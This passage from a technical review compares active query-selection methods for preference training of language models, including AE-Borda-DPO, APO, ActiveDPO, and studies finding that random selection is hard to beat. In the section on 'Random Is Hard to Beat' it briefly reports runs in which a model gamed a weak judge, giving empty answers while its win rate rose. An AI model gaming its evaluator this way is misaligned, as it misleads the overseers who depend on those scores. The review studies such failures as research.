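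Mehta and colleagues also used the quiz questions to check the dropout estimates. They gave the SFT model 20,560 test clues and measured how much the log-probabilities of the correct, wrong and empty answers varied across dropout masks. Wrong answers varied most. When the model answered, the correct answer varied less than the wrong one. When it abstained, even the correct answer varied a lot, while the empty answer varied very little. They concluded that the estimates are at least correlated with the model's knowledge.

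Much of this pattern could arise even if the variance does not measure what the model knows. Log-probabilities vary more for improbable answers. A fall in probability from 99% to 95% changes the logarithm by 0.04, while a fall from 5% to 1% changes it by 1.6. If the model gives wrong answers lower probabilities, their log-probabilities will vary more for that reason alone. The check also adds up the variance over tokens, and the empty answer has fewer tokens than the others. A better test would compare right and wrong answers of the same length and model probability. The check also does not test whether the intervals have the right width, so it does not support setting c to 4.

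### The 2025 experiments

For the 2025 version, Mehta and coauthors tested AE-Borda-DPO on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. The datasets were HH, SHP, Jeopardy! and Haikus, a second new dataset, on writing short poems. They tested eight of the twelve possible pairings of model and dataset. They kept the dropout rate, the strength of the DPO penalty and the value of c from 2023, but did not use quantization, the compression that had helped Llama-7B fit on the available GPUs.

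GPT-4o-mini labeled the new responses, and the larger GPT-4o judged the trained models. Mehta and coauthors report a gain of over 13%. Like the 10% figure from 2023, this compares the quality of models after training. Neither figure measures how many labels a developer would save in reaching the same quality.

One criticism of the 2023 experiments does not apply to these, because the learner now requests comparisons of new responses instead of choosing among stored pairs. But no people labelled the responses. Two models from the same company probably judge responses similarly, so GPT-4o is likely to rate a policy highly if it has learned GPT-4o-mini's preferences. This need not favour active selection over uniform sampling, since both can learn from the same labeller. However, the experiments do not show how well the method works with human raters, who disagree with one another and whose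 answers may be noisiest on the prompts where the learner is uncertain.

Human raters would also slow the method down. The learner needs each batch of 32 labels before it can choose the next, so 30,000 labels would take about 940 rounds. If each round took raters ten minutes, the rating would take more than six days nonstop. With uniform sampling, a developer can send out all the prompts at once. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, but the scores would be further out of date by the time the labels arrived.

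The main comparison in 2025 has uniform sampling as its only baseline, with no competing method such as US-DPO. A gain might therefore come from the specific rule that Mehta and colleagues derived from AE-Borda, from favoring uncertain prompts in general, or even from the score's tendency to favor long responses. The models are also small by current standards, and the gain may not carry over to stronger ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a different selection rule in online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found little or no benefit over random sampling. It suggests that stronger pretraining may leave even less room for improvement.

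## Does choosing the queries beat choosing them at random?

A learner that selects its own queries chooses which prompts to ask about and which responses to compare for each prompt. AE-Borda focuses on choosing the prompt and picks the second response at random. Some of the largest reductions in queries since AE-Borda have come from choosing responses to prompts that arrive in a fixed order, although the theory mostly concerns the choice of prompts.

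### A case where random prompts fail

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that a learner who samples prompts uniformly can end up with a large suboptimality gap. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, so the learner only has to find the weights. The features might come from a language model's last hidden layer.

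Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, work through the case in full. Each of N prompts has two responses, and the first is always better by the same amount. For all prompts but one, the responses differ only in the first feature. For the remaining prompt, the better response is higher on the second feature but lower on the first. A learner that picks prompts at random and has far fewer than N labels will probably never draw that prompt. It then trains only on comparisons in which the response higher on the first feature wins, gives that feature all the weight, and picks the wrong response to the prompt it missed. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the policy loses about 9.2 in reward on that prompt.

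APO (active preference optimization), Das and colleagues' algorithm, chooses queries whose feature differences are unlike those of its earlier queries. It would choose the odd prompt by its second query, and one correct label for each kind of prompt is enough to recover the weights.

The case matters only to a developer who cares about the worst prompt, because the random learner's loss averaged over the pool is about 0.0009. The case also depends on the odd prompt being extremely rare. If 1% of the pool were like it, 500 random draws would miss all such prompts less than 1% of the time. The odd prompt stands out by its features alone, so a rule that spread its queries over dissimilar prompts and ignored every label would do just as well as APO. The case is therefore as much evidence for choosing diverse prompts as for measuring uncertainty.

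### What careful selection can guarantee

Das and colleagues proved a lower bound of order d/√T for linear rewards that holds however the learner chooses its queries. In their hard case, every weight is either 1/√T or −1/√T, and the best action has to match the sign of each one. The weights are so small that T comparisons leave every sign uncertain, whatever the learner asks, and each wrong sign reduces the reward by about 1/√T. So careful selection cannot improve on the 1/√T rate in the worst case. It can only ensure that the learner achieves this rate on every prompt, including rare ones.

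For each prompt, APO finds the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain, given the feature differences it has already queried, and then it picks the prompt with the highest uncertainty. Its gap shrinks as d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms, where κ is the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope and also the safe value of L₁ for AE-Borda. AE-Borda's bound grows with κ rather than √κ, so the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows with κ² for AE-Borda and with κ for APO.

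Das and colleagues call the assumptions of Mehta and colleagues restrictive because they require the Borda function to belong to the same class of functions as the reward. With linear rewards and a logistic link, this usually fails. For example, if three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 5, their Borda values are about 0.26, 0.42 and 0.83, which are not a linear function of the rewards. The assumption does hold if every pair of prompt and response has its own feature, but then d is the number of pairs and the bound is useless. The objection is sound, although Das and colleagues' own assumption of linear rewards is also strong. Their other complaint, that AE-Borda is compared only with the "Borda winner", is weak, because under the Bradley-Terry model that action always has the highest reward.

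*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. It keeps APO's rule for choosing prompts, but compares the response the network currently scores highest with one that might plausibly be better. The method's gap shrinks as √(d̃/T), where d̃ is an "effective dimension". This is consistent with the lower bound, because d̃ grows with the logarithm of the number of responses and the hard case has 2^d responses. The analysis relies on approximations for very wide networks, and the experiments use synthetic preference data.

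### Early savings, and a direct test of AE-DPO

The first experiments with language models were encouraging. Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, studied a learner that is given its prompts and decides for each one whether to request a label. In theory, the number of labels it needs grows as d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between a best response and a worse one, so close calls again require many labels. The practical version matched DPO with about half the queries. However, the DPO baseline used all the labels, and DPO on a random half might have come close as well.

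*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced BAL-PM, which needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. Those savings are for training a preference model, which comes before training the language model itself. To avoid redundant queries, BAL-PM adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen, and Mehta and colleagues' language-model versions have no such bonus.

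Das and colleagues ran AE-DPO as a baseline. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters, and measured how often each trained model beat the SFT model:

| Method | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| APO | 72% |
| AE-DPO | 62% |
| APL, an earlier heuristic for choosing prompts and pairs | 56% |
| Random selection | 54% |

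In this test, APO used 10% of the labels and random selection used 40%. AE-DPO finished 8 points ahead of random selection, but some of the difference between AE-DPO and the other two may come from the training method. AE-DPO trains the language model directly with DPO, whereas the APO and random-selection models were trained by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

In a second test, on Anthropic's HH dataset with Gemma-2B, the model trained on pairs chosen by APO beat the SFT model 55% of the time. The model trained on randomly chosen pairs beat it only 40% of the time, so random selection left the model worse than it was before preference training. But Das and colleagues built this pool of 8,000 pairs to make selection matter. In 4,500 of the pairs the two responses were nearly tied, and only 1,000 had a clear winner. They note that random sampling is more likely to do harm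 in such a setting.

AE-DPO has had little other testing of this kind. The four more recent studies below include neither AE-DPO nor AE-Borda-DPO among their baselines.

### Gains from choosing responses

*ActiveDPO* chooses prompts and responses together. In each round it draws 1,000 prompts at random, has the current model write three responses to each, and selects 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. It scores each pair by how the model's parameters would have to change to shift the reward difference between the two responses, and favours pairs that would change them in directions earlier labels have not covered. It updates the scores after every pick, which reduces duplicates within a batch. It also rescales the scores so that response length does not determine which pairs it selects. The AE-DPO score still has this length bias.

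*ActiveDPO* generally reached higher rewards than random selection, APO and APL on summaries and long-form answers, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. APO was at a disadvantage because it kept its original responses while the other methods generated new ones as the model improved. The gains were smaller for larger models, and on one task with Llama-2-7B all the methods ended with similar rewards.

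In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used every prompt and selected only the responses. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models, estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and used various rules to pick one pair per prompt for an AI judge. They used the chosen pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column of results and 0.02 in the second as significant.

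| How the rule picks a pair | Gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely best, one likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large Qwen model's answer against a small one's, with no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

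Either of the two rules that select for a wide difference in quality produced a better model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The saving in annotations was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset.

Two of the other rows weaken the case for active learning. The standard bandit rules, which target uncertain comparisons or the best responses, did worse than random selection when DPO trained on the pairs directly. The best DPO result came from pairing responses from a strong model and a weak one, which required no labels. However, this method produced a poor reward model and lost much of its advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with similar algorithms. Part of the DPO gain from the likely-best-against-likely-worst rule comes from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the rule's lead over random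 selection is about 0.047 instead of 0.081.

### Where random selection held its own

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested APL, which first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are most varied, then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by DPO. Variety is a crude measure of what a model needs to learn, because a request for a poem has many good answers even when the model can predict exactly what raters like. AE-Borda instead selects prompts for which the value of the best response is uncertain.

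APL brought no consistent gain. In the harmlessness tests where GPT-5-mini supplied the labels and judged the results, random selection had the higher average win rate for all three models:

| Model | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

APL did have one advantage when the judge was a weak reward model. Some runs with random selection collapsed, meaning that the model learned to score well with the judge but lost its general abilities. In one example, it gave empty answers to every test prompt, yet its win rate rose above 70%. With Gemma-2B and two of the weaker judges, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by about 10 and 12 percentage points on average, while APL left it almost unchanged. The same happened for Llama-3.2-3B with one of those judges. Each average comes from only three runs, and the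 results vary enormously between runs, so they are evidence that APL avoided a few collapses, not that it helps consistently.

DPO's update rule may partly explain both findings. DPO makes a large update when the model's implied reward is higher for the wrong response, and a small one when it is already higher for the right response. If the right response's reward is higher by 3, the update is less than a tenth as large as it would be if the two rewards were equal. APL picks pairs with large differences in implied reward, so once the model is mostly right, many of the labels APL collects change the model little. That would slow both the learning from a good judge and the damage from a bad one.

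Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with APL, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took with random selection. At $3 an hour for the GPU, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle, so this expense, as with AE-DPO, matters mainly when labels are cheap.

### A tenfold saving without choosing prompts

The largest saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the performance of a conventional method that used 200,000. They took the prompts in a fixed, shuffled order, so the choice of prompts contributed nothing to this result, and they list choosing prompts as future work.

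Their experiments compare four methods to separate the effect of choosing the queries from other sources of the gain. The conventional method, offline RLHF, collects all its labels on responses from the initial model, then trains a reward model and then the language model. A periodic version repeats this with fresh responses after every 25,600 labels. An online version updates both models after every 64 labels, and raters compare two responses picked at random from 16 written by the current model. The full method differs from the online version mainly in how it picks the two responses. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts which response a rater would prefer, and selects the pair on which their predictions vary most.

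Comparing offline with online training therefore measures the benefit of frequent updates, and comparing online training with the full method measures the benefit of choosing responses. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both, and the tenfold figure combines them. That figure also depends on a small constant added to the training signal. Without it, online training improved for a while and then deteriorated. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this comes from extending a fitted curve for offline RLHF to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they used.

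Asghari and colleagues also tried to train the language model without a reward model, as AE-DPO and AE-Borda-DPO do. Their best attempt was somewhat better than offline RLHF but not competitive with their online method. One probable reason is that a reward model can score responses that no rater has seen, while DPO can learn only from pairs that someone has compared. After each batch of 64 labelled prompts, the online method also trains on 64 unlabelled ones.

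### How the results fit together

The studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to:

| Study | What the learner chooses | Largest model | Source of labels | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Prompts with stored pairs | 2B | Classifier or reward model | Random selection |
| *ActiveDPO* | Prompts and responses | 7B | Reward model | Random selection, APO, APL |
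| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 models | 8B | AI judge | Random pairs and other rules |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Prompts and responses | 7B | Reward models, GPT-5 models | Random selection |
| Asghari and colleagues | Responses from one model | 9B | Reward model | Offline RLHF |

The most important difference is probably what the labels are used to train. Asghari and colleagues gained by asking about the most uncertain pairs, while Melikidze and colleagues found that almost the same rule was worse than random selection for DPO. But Asghari and colleagues used those labels to train a reward model, and Melikidze and colleagues found that the rule did no harm to reward models. A close or puzzling comparison can correct a reward model's mistakes and still be a poor example for a language model to imitate. When Asghari and colleagues train the language model itself, they mostly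 use pairs that the reward model scores far apart, which also worked for Melikidze and colleagues.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that near-ties are the most informative queries. They aim to predict the winner of every pair correctly, and near-ties are the hard pairs to predict. They criticize the suboptimality gap because it doesn't measure accuracy on every pair. A model that always identifies the best response has a gap of zero even if it cannot rank the second and third.

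The range of candidates matters as well. Thirty models of different sizes produce answers of very different quality, which gives a selection rule a wide choice. Samples from one model are more alike, so a random pair may be almost as useful as a chosen one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes the strength of its baseline partly to this similarity and partly to pretraining, which leaves less for preference training to add. The shrinking gains in *ActiveDPO* also fit the pretraining explanation, but model strength cannot be the only factor, because the two studies with the largest savings used the largest models.

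None of the five studies collected new labels from people, a weakness they share with the 2025 experiments on AE-Borda-DPO. In most of the tests, the simulated rater that supplied the labels also graded the final model. BAL-PM needed fewer labels when tested on existing human labels, which is some evidence that choosing the queries can help even when human judgements are noisy.

The evidence is thinnest for choosing prompts, which is the distinctive part of Mehta and colleagues' work. Das and colleagues selected prompts whose two responses were already fixed, so a query might have been useful because of its prompt or because of its responses. *ActiveDPO* and *Random Is Hard to Beat* changed how both prompts and responses were chosen, and the two studies with the largest savings did not choose prompts.
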